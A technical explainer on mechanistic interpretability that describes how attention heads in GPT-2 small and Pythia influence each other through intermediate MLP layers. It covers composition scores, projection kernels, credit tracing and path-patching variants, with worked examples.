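# How attention heads influence each other through the MLP layers between them

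## Attention heads, MLP layers and the paths between two heads

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score for every token that might come next. It does this through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Attention heads move information from one token position to another. The MLP layer is a small network with one hidden layer that transforms the information at each position separately. The main example here is OpenAI's GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

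Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's internals how it produces its outputs. The result is typically a circuit, a small set of components and connections that accounts for one behaviour. An arrow from one head to a later head in a circuit diagram doesn't show whether the later head uses the earlier head's output directly or uses what the MLP layers between them compute from it. The weights almost completely determine a direct connection, while a connection through an MLP can change from prompt to prompt.

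### The residual stream

At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which in GPT-2 small has 768 numbers. It starts as an embedding of the token and its position. Every head and every MLP then adds its own output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the view that most later work adopted: the stream does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it. "Reading" from the stream means multiplying it by a matrix, and "writing" to it means adding a vector. At any one position,

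stream entering layer b = embedding + all head outputs from layers 0 to b−1 + all MLP outputs from layers 0 to b−1.

Each component only adds to the stream, so when a head in layer 6 reads it, the output of a head in layer 2 is still one term of the sum. A later component can cancel that term by adding its negative, but the term itself doesn't change. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of heads and neurons that cancel earlier outputs this way. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into logits, the scores for each possible next token.

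### What a head reads and writes

A head does two separable things: it computes where to attend and moves information from there. To compute where to attend, it forms a query from the stream at the current position and a key from the stream at that position and each earlier one. The attention score is the dot product of query and key, divided by a constant. A softmax turns the scores into the attention pattern, a set of positive weights that sum to one. To move information, the head computes a value vector at each source position, averages the values using those weights, and projects the result back into the stream at the current position.

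Four weight matrices do this work, but they matter only in pairs. The query and key matrices combine into the QK matrix, and the output and value matrices combine into the OV matrix. Writing x(t) for the stream at position t and A(t,s) for the attention that position t pays to position s:

- score of t on s = x(t)ᵀ · QK · x(s), up to the constant
- head output at t = sum over s of A(t,s) · OV · x(s)

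*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) repeats the usual interpretation that QK captures where information comes from and OV captures what information moves. In GPT-2 small, both are 768 by 768 matrices with rank at most 64. Each head therefore reads from and writes to only a small part of the residual stream, so two heads can easily have no influence on each other.

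When a later head uses an earlier head's output, researchers call this composition. Its three kinds differ in where the output enters the later head. In Q-composition, the output enters the queries and changes where the head attends from a given position. In K-composition, it enters the keys and changes which positions match a query. In V-composition, it enters the values and changes the information the head moves, but not its attention pattern.

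### The indirect object identification task

The best-studied example of all three is a circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Choosing the name that has appeared only once is enough to solve the task.

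Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. GPT-2 small averages 3.56 over 100,000 examples. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gives the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of cases.

Their circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, five of which perform the main steps of the computation. The table lists the main heads in those five, written as layer.head, with both numbered from zero.

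| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends to | Output enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | keys of the induction heads |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | values of the S-inhibition heads |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | values of the S-inhibition heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | queries of the name movers |
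| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | the logits |

The "S" stands for the subject, John. The previous-token heads leave a trace of "John" at the word after it, which lets the induction heads at the second "John" attend to that word. Duplicate-token heads attend directly to the first "John". The induction and duplicate-token heads both pass on a signal that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared. The S-inhibition heads carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it lowers the name movers' attention to "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. The other two classes are negative name movers, which make the right answer less likely, and backup name movers, which take over when an experimenter disables the regular ones.

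Which heads belong to each class is not entirely settled. Wang and colleagues also counted head 0.10 as a "fuzzy" duplicate-token head, and Yamagiwa and colleagues replaced it with head 0.5 when they recomputed the scores. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) still include the task among six test tasks for Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 models.

The logic of IOI does not require an MLP. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models without MLPs or normalisation on a symbolic version of the task with six names and a rigid format. A model with one layer and two heads solved it perfectly. This version is much simpler than English sentences, but the result implies that any role MLPs play between GPT-2's heads depends on how GPT-2 learned the task, and has to be measured.

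### Why the direct path is a fixed matrix product

Suppose that head 1 sits in an earlier layer than head 2. The output of head 1 at a position is a weighted sum of OV₁ · x over the positions it attends to. That output is a term in the stream, so the matrices of head 2 act on it as it stands. Multiplying out gives one product for each kind of composition:

- V-composition: OV₂ · OV₁
- K-composition: QK₂ · OV₁
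- Q-composition: OV₁ᵀ · QK₂

Anyone with the weights can compute these products without running the model. The prompt still determines what the stream contains and how much each head attends to each position. To separate out the role of attention, Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining two runs, where the first records all attention patterns and the second reuses them instead of computing new ones. In a model made only of attention heads, the second run is a linear function of the input tokens. V-composition then behaves like a separate head, a "virtual attention head" with pattern A₂A₁ and OV matrix OV₂ · OV₁.

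For Q- and K-composition, the matrix products determine what head 1 contributes to head 2's attention scores before the softmax. How much that contribution changes the attention pattern depends on the scores of all the competing positions, so the effect on the output can vary even though the matrix is fixed.

Before each head or MLP reads the stream, layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The mean subtraction, scale and shift can be folded into the neighbouring weights, but the division can't, because the standard deviation depends on the input. The direct path is therefore a fixed matrix times a positive number that varies with prompt and position.

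Researchers commonly treat the normalisation scale as a constant, which is sometimes a rough approximation. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, estimated each head's direct effect on GPT-2 small's logits in two ways. Both removed the head's output, but one held the scale constant and the other let it respond. The average gap between the estimates was 49% of the average effect. They also fine-tuned all four sizes of GPT-2 to run without dividing by the scale, which raised cross-entropy loss by between 0.03 and 0.1 on a filtered test set. Although GPT-2 hardly needs the rescaling, ignoring it can still make measurements on the original model inaccurate.

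### What an MLP in between changes

An MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = W_out · GeLU(W_in · x + b_in) + b_out.

The hidden layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. GeLU is a smooth function that stays near zero for clearly negative inputs and passes clearly positive ones through almost unchanged. Without GeLU, the V-composition path through the MLP would be another constant matrix product, OV₂ · W_out · W_in · OV₁.

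A single neuron shows why. Suppose it uses the simpler function ReLU, which replaces negative inputs with zero, and head 1 adds 2 to its input. If everything else in the stream contributes −3, the neuron outputs 0 with or without the head. If the rest contributes −1, the head raises the output from 0 to 1, and if it contributes +1, from 1 to 3. The head writes the same vector each time, but its effect through the neuron is 0, 1 or 2.

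The example also shows how an MLP can combine signals. With a background of −3, two heads that each add 2 have no effect separately, but together they raise the output to 1. There is no obviously right way to divide that 1 between the two heads. This problem does not arise on the direct path, where contributions add.

For a given prompt, one can still approximate the MLP layer between two heads with the matrix W_out · D · W_in, where D is diagonal and holds the slope of each neuron's GeLU at its current input. The approximation is accurate only for small changes, and D depends on the whole residual stream at that position, including the outputs of heads unrelated to the connection under study. A gradient through the MLP therefore describes the connection on one input and may not describe it on others. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024)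 gives this input dependence as the reason for replacing MLPs with transcoders, sparser networks that imitate an MLP layer's output.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024), reading the weights worked for the early heads of a small model. For later layers this analysis became intractable because heads could compose through the MLP, so the evidence had to come from interventions. Newer designs do not make the problem easier, because they make the MLP layer's response depend on its input in additional ways. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists two such designs, gated MLPs in Llama 3 and mixtures of many MLPs in DeepSeek-V3.

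MLPs are also a substantial part of the circuits that automated methods find. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani counted MLP blocks as roughly 4% of the components but up to 41% of a task's circuit. In circuits for the Gemma 2 models, one of their two methods selected MLP blocks almost exclusively. These figures indicate that MLPs matter to the tasks, but they don't measure how often MLPs matter because they carry one particular head's influence to another.

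### Counting the paths

In each GPT-2 layer, the attention heads write to the residual stream before the MLP reads from it. A signal from a head in layer a to a head in a later layer b can therefore pass through any of the b−a MLPs in layers a through b−1. Since the signal can go through or around each MLP, there are 2^(b−a) paths that involve no other head. One of these, the direct path, avoids every MLP. The other 2^(b−a) − 1 are MLP-mediated.

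All these paths stay at one token position, since only heads move information between positions. For S-inhibition head 8.6 and name mover head 9.9, that position is the final "to". Only MLP 8 lies between the two heads, so there are 2 paths, one directly along the residual stream and one through MLP 8.

Induction head 6.9 reads the output of previous-token head 2.2 at the word "went", and MLPs 2, 3, 4 and 5 lie between them. There are 16 paths from one head to the other: the direct one, 4 through a single MLP, 6 through two, 4 through three, and 1 through all four. *Talking Heads* (2024) gives duplicate-token head 3.0 and S-inhibition head 7.9 as an example of V-composition, and that pair also has 16 paths. Each additional MLP doubles the number, so there are 256 paths from head 0.1 to head 8.6.

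MLP 5 receives the original output of head 2.2 together with any changes MLPs 2, 3 and 4 made in response to it. It applies its nonlinearity to the total, so the effects of the different routes from head 2.2 do not simply add up. The effect of one route is well defined only once the experimenter has specified what happens on the others.

The word "direct" can mislead for the same reason. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, an experiment that replaces a head's output with its value on another prompt, but only along chosen paths. They called a path direct if it ran through residual connections and MLPs but no other head. By this definition, the "direct effect" of head 2.2 on head 6.9 covers all 16 paths.

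Some model families run the attention heads and MLP of each layer in parallel. The Pythia models, built for studying how language models change with size and training, take this design from earlier work because it trains faster without hurting performance, according to *Pythia* (2023). *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), which describes a larger model of the same design, gives the layer's output as x + Attn(LN(x)) + FF(LN(x)), where LN is layer normalisation and FF is the MLP. The heads and MLP read the same x, so the first MLP that can receive the output of layer a's heads is in layer a+1.

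In a Pythia model, there are b−a−1 MLPs between a head in layer a and a head in layer b, one fewer than in GPT-2, and half as many paths. Heads in layers 2 and 6 have 8 paths between them instead of 16. Heads in neighbouring layers have only the direct path, so no MLP can mediate between them. Comparisons of GPT-2 and Pythia should match pairs of heads by the number of MLPs between them. For example, layers 8 and 9 of GPT-2 correspond to layers 8 and 10 of a Pythia model.

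## Finding candidate connections before intervening

GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. In each pair, the earlier head can affect the later head's queries, keys or values, which makes 28,512 candidate connections. Intervening on each of them over many prompts is slow, so it is faster to rank the candidates first and intervene only on the most promising. The ranking can be computed from the weights alone or from a single run of the model. The usual weight-based scores for two heads leave out the MLPs between them, so they can miss connections that depend on those MLPs.

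### The composition score

The direct path between two heads is a fixed 768 by 768 matrix product, which is too large to read entry by entry. Elhage and colleagues reduced it to one number, now usually called the composition score. Write W for the earlier head's OV matrix and R for the matrix through which the later head reads. R is the later head's QK matrix for keys, the transpose of that matrix for queries, and its OV matrix for values. Then

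C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 when the later head reads nothing that the earlier head can write.

Suppose the stream has four dimensions. The earlier head writes along the first axis with strength 2 and along the second with strength 1. The later head reads the first axis with strength 2 and the third with strength 1. They share only the first axis, so ‖RW‖ = 2 × 2 = 4. Each head's norm is √(2² + 1²) = √5, so C = 4/(√5 × √5) = 0.8. If the later head instead reads the first axis with strength 1 and the third with strength 2, C falls to 2/5 = 0.4, even though it reads the same axes.

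In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026; not the Wang of the IOI study) calculated the score expected by chance. If one side's directions are random, the average of C² is exactly 1/d, where d is the width of the stream, whatever the strengths. In the four-dimensional example that is 0.25, so the first score (C² = 0.64) is above chance and the second (0.16) is below it. In GPT-2 small it is 1/768, or a C of about 0.036, so a score that looks tiny can be well above chance.

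Elhage and colleagues used the score on a two-layer model without MLPs, where it identified the link from a previous-token head to the keys of the induction heads. They later corrected the diagram because a software bug had hidden some of the other composition in the model, but this link still appeared. The score can be hard to interpret even in models this small. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) compared it with interventions on activations in another two-layer model and found that the scores still showed the main connections but were much noisier than the intervention results.

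In GPT-2 small, *Talking Heads* found that head pairs known to interact didn't reliably outscore random pairs. The signal became clearer after splitting each head's matrix into 64 components, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another. For the link to the queries of name mover head 9.9, one component of S-inhibition head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average component. Deleting the top-scoring component from a single S-inhibition head usually cut the name mover's preference for attending to the right name by 7–14%, though it made little difference for head 7.3. The same approach did not isolate a comparably small channel for K-composition.

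### What a head-to-head score leaves out

The formula contains no MLP weights. If the earlier head writes only along the first axis and the later head reads only along the third, C is 0, but a single neuron in an MLP between them is enough to connect them if it reads the first axis and writes along the third. A low score is therefore evidence against a direct connection, but not against one through an MLP.

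A high score doesn't show that the model uses the channel. Wang describes the scores as measuring "potential connectivity, not traffic". On a given prompt, the earlier head may write almost nothing in the shared direction, or write at a position the later head doesn't read from. Another component may also cancel what the earlier head writes before the later head reads it.

Yamagiwa and colleagues tried to improve the ranking by ignoring the strengths. Their projection kernel compares the 64-dimensional space that one head writes to with the 64-dimensional space from which another computes its queries, keys or values. The kernel is the sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles between the two spaces, and ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 64 (identical spaces). For two random spaces in GPT-2 small, it would average 64²/768, or about 5.3. In the four-dimensional example, the kernel is 1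 in both versions because the heads always share one dimension.

They then checked whether high-ranking pairs contained heads with a known role in the IOI task. The kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265 on a combined measure of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. A method scores well on this measure if it finds the right heads, even if the link between them isn't part of the circuit.

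A ranking like this can miss a lot. The kernel's top 20 for values includes none of the IOI circuit's links from duplicate-token and induction heads to the S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues' path patching let the MLPs in between respond, so those MLPs may carry part of the influence. Alternatively, the direct channel may be too narrow to stand out when comparing whole heads. That seems likely for duplicate-token head 3.0, since *Talking Heads* found that it reaches the S-inhibition heads mainly through two of its 64 components. The kernel can't distinguish between these explanations because, as Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge, it ignores MLP layers.

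### A map of all the pairs

Wang computed the composition score for every eligible pair of components in seven models: three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M, and Pythia models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The components include individual MLP neurons as well as heads. Scoring the 633 million pairs in GPT-2 small took 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

Scoring above chance is a weak test, because 47% of the head-to-head scores in GPT-2 small are at least two standard deviations above the chance level. Wang therefore compared each score with others of the same kind at the same distance in layers and kept the outliers, aiming for at most 5% false discoveries. This selected 1,051 of the 28,512 candidates, or 3.7%. Because the test is relative, that figure is not an estimate of how many connections the model uses.

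The selected connections tend to be longer than eligible pairs overall, with a median length of five layers compared with four. About 6% of pairs up to five layers apart have at least one selected connection, compared with 11–14% of pairs seven or more layers apart. For heads five layers apart, the head-to-head score covers only one of the 32 paths between them that avoid other heads.

The map recovers a known circuit without any information about behaviour. Induction heads copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and previous-token heads help them find it. For all five GPT-2 small heads that Wang classed as induction heads, the top-ranked input to the keys is previous-token head 4.11.

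Wang also used the selected connections to sort the heads into communities. One community of 30 heads contains all five induction heads and the name movers 9.6 and 9.9. To test it, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens and then repeated them. Random tokens are unpredictable the first time, so any improvement in prediction on the second block comes from copying. Freezing the outputs of all 30 heads at their averages removed 94.7% of the improvement, while freezing random sets of heads matched by layer removed a median of 1.9%. Freezing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%.

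The comparison is less clear in some other models. In Pythia-2.8B the community holds 443 of the 1,024 heads, so random sets matched by layer had to include many of the same heads. These sets destroyed 90.5% of the improvement, while random sets drawn only from outside the community destroyed 2.9%. In GPT-Neo even the sets from outside the community destroyed 63.5%, and Wang doesn't count that model as evidence.

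This is good evidence that we can use the weights to locate heads that work together, but weaker evidence about the direct paths between them, because freezing a head's output blocks all of its effects on later layers, including those that pass through the MLPs.

### Why two neuron scores don't make a path

Unlike the projection kernel, Wang's map covers both halves of a route through an MLP. Let r be the vector along which a neuron reads and w the vector along which it writes. The two scores are

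- head 1 to neuron: ‖rᵀ · OV₁‖ / (‖r‖ ‖OV₁‖)
- neuron to head 2: ‖R · w‖ / (‖R‖ ‖w‖)

GPT-2 small has about 10 million pairs of these two kinds. It is tempting to look for neurons that score highly on both and call the result a connection. But the change that head 1 makes to the stream through the neuron is

w · [g(a + δ) − g(a)],

where g is the activation function, δ is what head 1 adds to the neuron's input, and a is the rest of that input. The first score bears on δ and the second on w. Neither contains a, which decides whether the neuron is active. The ReLU neuron in the earlier example would have the same two scores whether it passed on 0, 1 or 2.

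The scores also have no sign. Two neurons that write opposite vectors can both score highly while their effects on head 2 cancel, and each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons whose effects must be summed. At every step, layer normalisation introduces another factor that varies with the prompt. Transcoder features could replace neurons in these formulas, as Wang points out, but their activations also depend on the prompt.

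To test the second half of such a route, Wang ranked neurons by their scores into the five induction heads, then froze the top-ranked ones at their averages. Freezing the top 100 removed only 0.6% of GPT-2 small's copying improvement. Freezing the top 1,000, which are 2.7% of the model's neurons, removed 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for matched random neurons. Ranking by score identifies neurons that matter, but the effect is spread over hundreds of them.

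Many of the highest-scoring neurons are in layer 4, where they could receive the output of head 4.11, the previous-token head. This is consistent with an MLP-mediated path from that head to the induction heads, but the experiment doesn't establish one because it didn't test what those neurons were responding to. Four of the five induction heads also rank in the bottom three of their layer's twelve heads for input from neurons, so induction is probably a poor place to look for strong mediation.

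### Tracing credit through MLPs on one prompt

Finding out which neurons are active requires running the model. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, do this with a method called UNPACK. It runs the model once on a prompt and records the attention patterns and the MLP activations. Holding these fixed, it works backwards and divides up the credit for an output:

1. It starts from a logit or a logit difference and credits each component with the amount its output adds. It can also start from a head or an MLP inside the model.
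2. Within an MLP, it divides the credit among neurons according to how much each contributed to the output. Within a head, it divides the credit among the positions that the head attends to.
3. It passes a neuron's credit to the earlier components that wrote its input, in proportion to what they added. For a head, it splits the credit equally between queries, keys and values, and then divides each third among the components that wrote that input.
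4. It repeats the last two steps until all the credit reaches the embeddings.

An inactive neuron passes on no credit, so credit reflects whether a neuron was active, which the weight scores do not. Dividing an active neuron's credit among its inputs still requires a convention. If the head adds 2 to the input of the earlier ReLU neuron and everything else adds 1, the input is 3 and the head gets two thirds of the credit. If everything else adds −1, the input is only 1, and dividing in proportion would give the head 200% and the rest −100%. UNPACK limits this by keeping the divisor at or above 80% of the summed absolute contributions, which is 2.4 here, so the head gets 83% and the rest −42%. Credit can differ from the effect of changing the head because it describes the run that took place. In this second case, removing the head would make the input −1 and eliminate all of the neuron's output.

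Chen and colleagues compared a simpler measure from the same framework with ablation in five Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The measure is how strongly a component's output changes the attention scores of all later heads, or the neuron inputs of all later MLPs. For the ablations, they subtracted that output from the inputs to the later heads, or the later MLPs, and recorded how much worse the model predicted text. Within a layer, the rank correlation between the measure and the drop in prediction quality averaged 0.72–0.86 for heads and 0.86–0.96 for MLPs, though they sampled only about five components per layer. Because each ablation affected every later head or every later MLP at once, the result supports the measure as an estimate of a component's overall influence but doesn't test any single head-to-head path.

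The IOI rankings bear more directly on that question. Over 100 prompts, Chen and colleagues started from the later heads of each known connection and ranked the earlier heads by credit, leaving out layer 0. The table gives the median rank of the highest-ranked head in each class and how often any head of that class appeared.

| Later heads | Branch | Earlier heads | Median rank | Appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
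| Name mover | Queries | S-inhibition | 1 | 100% |
| Name mover | Keys | S-inhibition | 10 | 48% |
| S-inhibition | Values | Duplicate-token | 1 | 95% |
| S-inhibition | Values | Induction | 2 | 96% |
| Induction | Keys | Previous-token | 3 | 98% |

The connections that path patching established all rank near the top in the correct branch (query, key or value). S-inhibition heads rank first for the name movers' queries but only tenth for their keys. The links into the S-inhibition heads' values, which the projection kernel's top 20 missed, rank first and second here. These ranks don't show how much of the credit passed through an MLP.

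Leaving out layer 0 made a large difference. When it was included, duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 0.10 put their class at or near the top of most rankings, even for connections they aren't known to take part in. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on control prompts in which no name repeats, leaving no duplicate to detect. Duplicate-token head 3.0's share of the credit into the S-inhibition heads fell from 4.4% to 0.2%, while head 0.1's share rose from 10.8% to 14.7%. The layer-0 heads appeared in nearly every ranking with or without the task, which Chen and colleagues compare to a bias term. Head 0.1's high credit is therefore not evidence that it belongs to the published IOI circuit, although it does.

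UNPACK can also rank connections into and out of MLPs. Chen and colleagues tested this on a GPT-2 small circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had mapped by path patching in 2023. The task is to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. With layer-0 components excluded, every group of inputs named in the earlier study had at least one member with a median rank in the top four. A large group can meet this standard easily because only one member has to rank high. The six heads reported to feed MLP 8, for example, have median ranks from 2 (head 5.5) to 31 (head 8.8) out of 60 components. Chen and colleagues had no matching prompts without the task, so they could not use the control that had exposed the layer-0 heads in IOI.

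## Running path patching with the MLPs recomputed or frozen

Path patching tests whether one attention head influences a later one by changing the earlier head's output and measuring the effect on the later head. The MLPs between them can either be recomputed with the change or frozen at their outputs on the original prompt. These two settings measure different effects, but published work calls both path patching.

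### The four forward passes

Wang and colleagues work with pairs of prompts. The original is an IOI sentence, and the replacement fills the same template with three unrelated names, so no name repeats. To test whether previous-token head 2.2 affects the keys of induction head 6.9 at the word "went", their procedure runs the model four times:

1. Pass A runs the replacement prompt and records all activations.
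2. Pass B runs the original prompt and records all activations.
3. Pass C runs the original prompt again, but with head 2.2's output from pass A. All other heads keep their outputs from pass B, while the MLPs and layer normalisation recompute. The experimenter saves the keys that head 6.9 would compute from the resulting stream.
4. Pass D runs the original prompt with the saved keys in head 6.9. Everything that depends on those keys recomputes.

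The result is how much the logit difference changes from the unpatched model to pass D, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts. A large drop means the connection matters for the task.

MLPs enter this procedure twice. In pass D, MLPs 6 to 11 help carry the effect of the new keys to the logits, which has no bearing on how the two heads are connected. Pass C determines that. There, MLPs 2, 3, 4 and 5 each read a stream containing the new output of head 2.2, and their own outputs change in response. Write Δh for the change in the head's output and Δ₂ to Δ₅ for the changes in the MLPs' outputs. The stream that head 6.9 reads at "went" then changes by

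Δh + Δ₂ + Δ₃ + Δ₄ + Δ₅.

The first term is the direct path, and the other four contain the 15 paths through the MLPs. Freezing the other heads blocks every path through a third head, but the MLPs are still recomputed, so Wang and colleagues' "direct effect" includes the paths through them.

Wang and colleagues explain in an appendix how they treat MLPs. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) follows them and states explicitly that it patches only paths between heads and lets the MLPs recompute. Variengien, who co-wrote the IOI paper, later tested the circuit with all MLPs allowed on every path, because the original study had not examined the MLPs.

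### Freezing the MLPs, or using only their response

If the MLPs also keep their outputs from pass B, the terms Δ₂ to Δ₅ disappear and only Δh reaches the later head. Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) froze the MLPs this way in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, which studies a transformer that scores how relevant a document is to a search query. They describe the same four passes and cite Wang and colleagues, but in pass C they freeze everything except the sender and the receiver. Their search could therefore miss a connection where one head influences another mainly through an MLP.

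Nanda's *Attribution Patching* calls this version direct path patching. It doesn't need a full pass C, because the experimenter can subtract the earlier head's old output from the later head's input and add the new one. The paper also describes a faster approximation, which multiplies the change in the earlier head's output by the gradient at the later head's input. This estimates the direct path for every pair of heads from two forward passes and one backward pass.

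Gradient estimates are riskier for effects that run through MLPs. Suppose a ReLU neuron has an input of −3 and the head adds 4. The neuron's output rises from 0 to 1, but the gradient at −3 is zero, so the estimated change is zero. Partly for this reason, Nanda expects the approximation to work badly in circuits that rely heavily on MLPs.

The opposite experiment removes Δh from the later head's input and keeps the MLP terms. The experimenter runs pass C with the MLPs recomputed, so that they respond to the new output, then subtracts Δh from the stream just before the later head reads it.

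Path patching also involves a choice between recomputing the layer normalisation scale and freezing it. Even with frozen MLPs, the patch can change this scale, and so change how strongly the later head reads everything else. Wang and colleagues recompute the scale. Freezing it isolates the matrix product but can give quite different numbers, as Baroni and colleagues found for effects on GPT-2's logits.

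| Variant | What changes in the later head's input | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs recomputed | Δh and all MLP responses | How much does the earlier head matter to the later one by any route without a third head? |
| MLPs frozen | Δh | How much does it matter through the residual stream alone? |
| MLP response only | All MLP responses | How much would the MLPs' response do by itself? |
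| Each MLP a node | The output of one component | Which single connections does the behaviour depend on? |
| Whole paths | The chosen paths | Does this route matter, given what happens on the others? |

### Treating each MLP as a node

The first three variants treat the MLPs as a group. To find out which MLP matters, the experimenter has to make each one a separate node in the graph. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), Hanna, Liu and Variengien's study of the year-completion task, uses individual heads and MLPs as nodes. To measure MLP 10's direct contribution to the logits, it replaces that contribution with its value on a prompt where the war starts in 1701, and leaves MLP 10's output to layer 11 unchanged. To measure how much the heads of layer 10 matter through MLP 10, it patches the path from those heads through MLP 10 to the logits.

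Automated circuit discovery usually works with single edges. ACDC, a widely used algorithm, works backwards from the logits, patching one edge at a time and keeping those that change the output enough. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) point out in *IPE* that patching an edge this way measures more than one path. When ACDC patches the edge from a head to an MLP, the MLP's new output goes to every later component, so the edge's score combines all the routes from the MLP to the logits.

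Patching may show that head 1 affects an MLP and that the same MLP affects head 2, without showing that head 1 affects head 2 through that MLP. The MLP has thousands of neurons, and head 1 could change one group of them while head 2 reads the output of another. Testing the connection requires a patch along the whole path from head 1 through the MLP to head 2.

### Giving each path its own copy of the input

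Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, set out a general way to specify such paths. Consider a model with an earlier head h, one MLP m and a later head r. If x is the embedded prompt, r receives

x + h(x) + m(x + h(x)).

The output of h appears twice because both m and r use it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues expand the graph so that each use has its own copy of everything before it, an operation they call "treeify". Numbering the copies of the input gives

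r( x₀ + h(x₁) + m( x₂ + h(x₃) ) ).

With the original prompt in all four places, this is the ordinary model. Putting the replacement prompt in x₁ alone changes the direct path, putting it in x₃ alone changes the path through the MLP, and putting it in both reproduces pass C. x₂ determines the rest of the MLP's input, which is not part of either path from h. The expanded graph has one copy of the earlier head for each path to the later one, so it contains 16 copies of head 2.2 when the later head is 6.9.

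Wang and colleagues patch the connection under study and look for a drop in performance. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead name the paths that are supposed to matter, patch all the others, and check that the output stays the same. They average the remaining discrepancy over many pairs of prompts and divide it by the discrepancy under a baseline hypothesis. The proportion explained is one minus that ratio.

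They used this to test the standard account of induction in a two-layer model without MLPs, in which a previous-token head supplies the induction heads' keys, while their queries and values come directly from the token embeddings. When they patched every other path into the induction heads, this account explained only 28.2% of those heads' effect on the loss. Adding further paths, such as those from layer-0 heads that attend to their own position, eventually raised the figure to 73.5%, which shows that a circuit diagram can include the right heads but omit most of the paths that matter.

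A high proportion explained shows that the named paths are sufficient, but not that the other paths do nothing. For example, if the direct path and the MLP-mediated path would each produce the same attention pattern on its own, a hypothesis that names only the direct path can score close to 100%.

### Why separate paths may not add up

Brunello and colleagues also measure whole paths, each in isolation. They take the change that leaves the head, add it to the original input of the next component on the path, and compute how that component's output changes:

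Δ_next = f(s + Δ) − f(s),

where f is the component, s its original input and Δ the incoming change. They repeat the step until they reach the logits. On a public benchmark for circuit discovery, their method with replacement prompts nearly matched edge patching on GPT-2 small's IOI task. It did far worse than edge patching on Qwen-2.5, where they suspect that their search found too few edges.

Isolating paths can give misleading results when two of them meet in the same MLP. In the earlier example, a ReLU neuron with a background of −3 responds only when two inputs of 2 arrive together. Both inputs could come from one head, one directly and the other through an earlier MLP. Adding either path's contribution alone then has no effect. But if the experimenter starts from the run with both and removes one, the output falls from 1 to 0, so each path appears to account for the entire output.

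Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call these two directions noising and denoising. Noising inserts activations from the replacement prompt into a run on the original prompt, and shows which activations the model's behaviour depends on. Denoising inserts original activations into a run on the replacement prompt, and shows which are enough to restore the behaviour. If an MLP needs two inputs together, noising finds both and denoising finds neither when inputs are patched one at a time. If either input is enough, the reverse is true. Wang and colleagues' procedure is noising, but it patches the direct and MLP-mediated paths together, so neither can compensate for the other. If the MLPs are frozen, noising can miss a direct path, because the MLPs' original outputs may be enough to keep the later head working.

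### Splitting one effect into direct and mediated parts

Even with a single MLP and no interaction inside it, the direct share can depend on the order of the calculation. Suppose a later head attends equally to two tokens and ignores all others. A patch raises the score of one token by 0.4 through the direct path and by 1.1 through the MLP. The softmax gives that token attention 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is its score minus the other token's score.

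| What reaches the later head | Change in score | Attention to the token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.500 | – |
| Direct path only | 0.4 | 0.599 | 0.099 |
| MLP response only | 1.1 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| Both | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.318 |

The separate increases add up to 0.349, more than the 0.318 that the two paths produce together. If the direct path comes first, before the MLP responds, it accounts for 0.099 of the 0.318, or 31%. If it comes last, after the MLP has responded, it raises attention only from 0.750 to 0.818, which is 21% of the total increase. Both percentages are correct because they measure the direct path's effect under different conditions.

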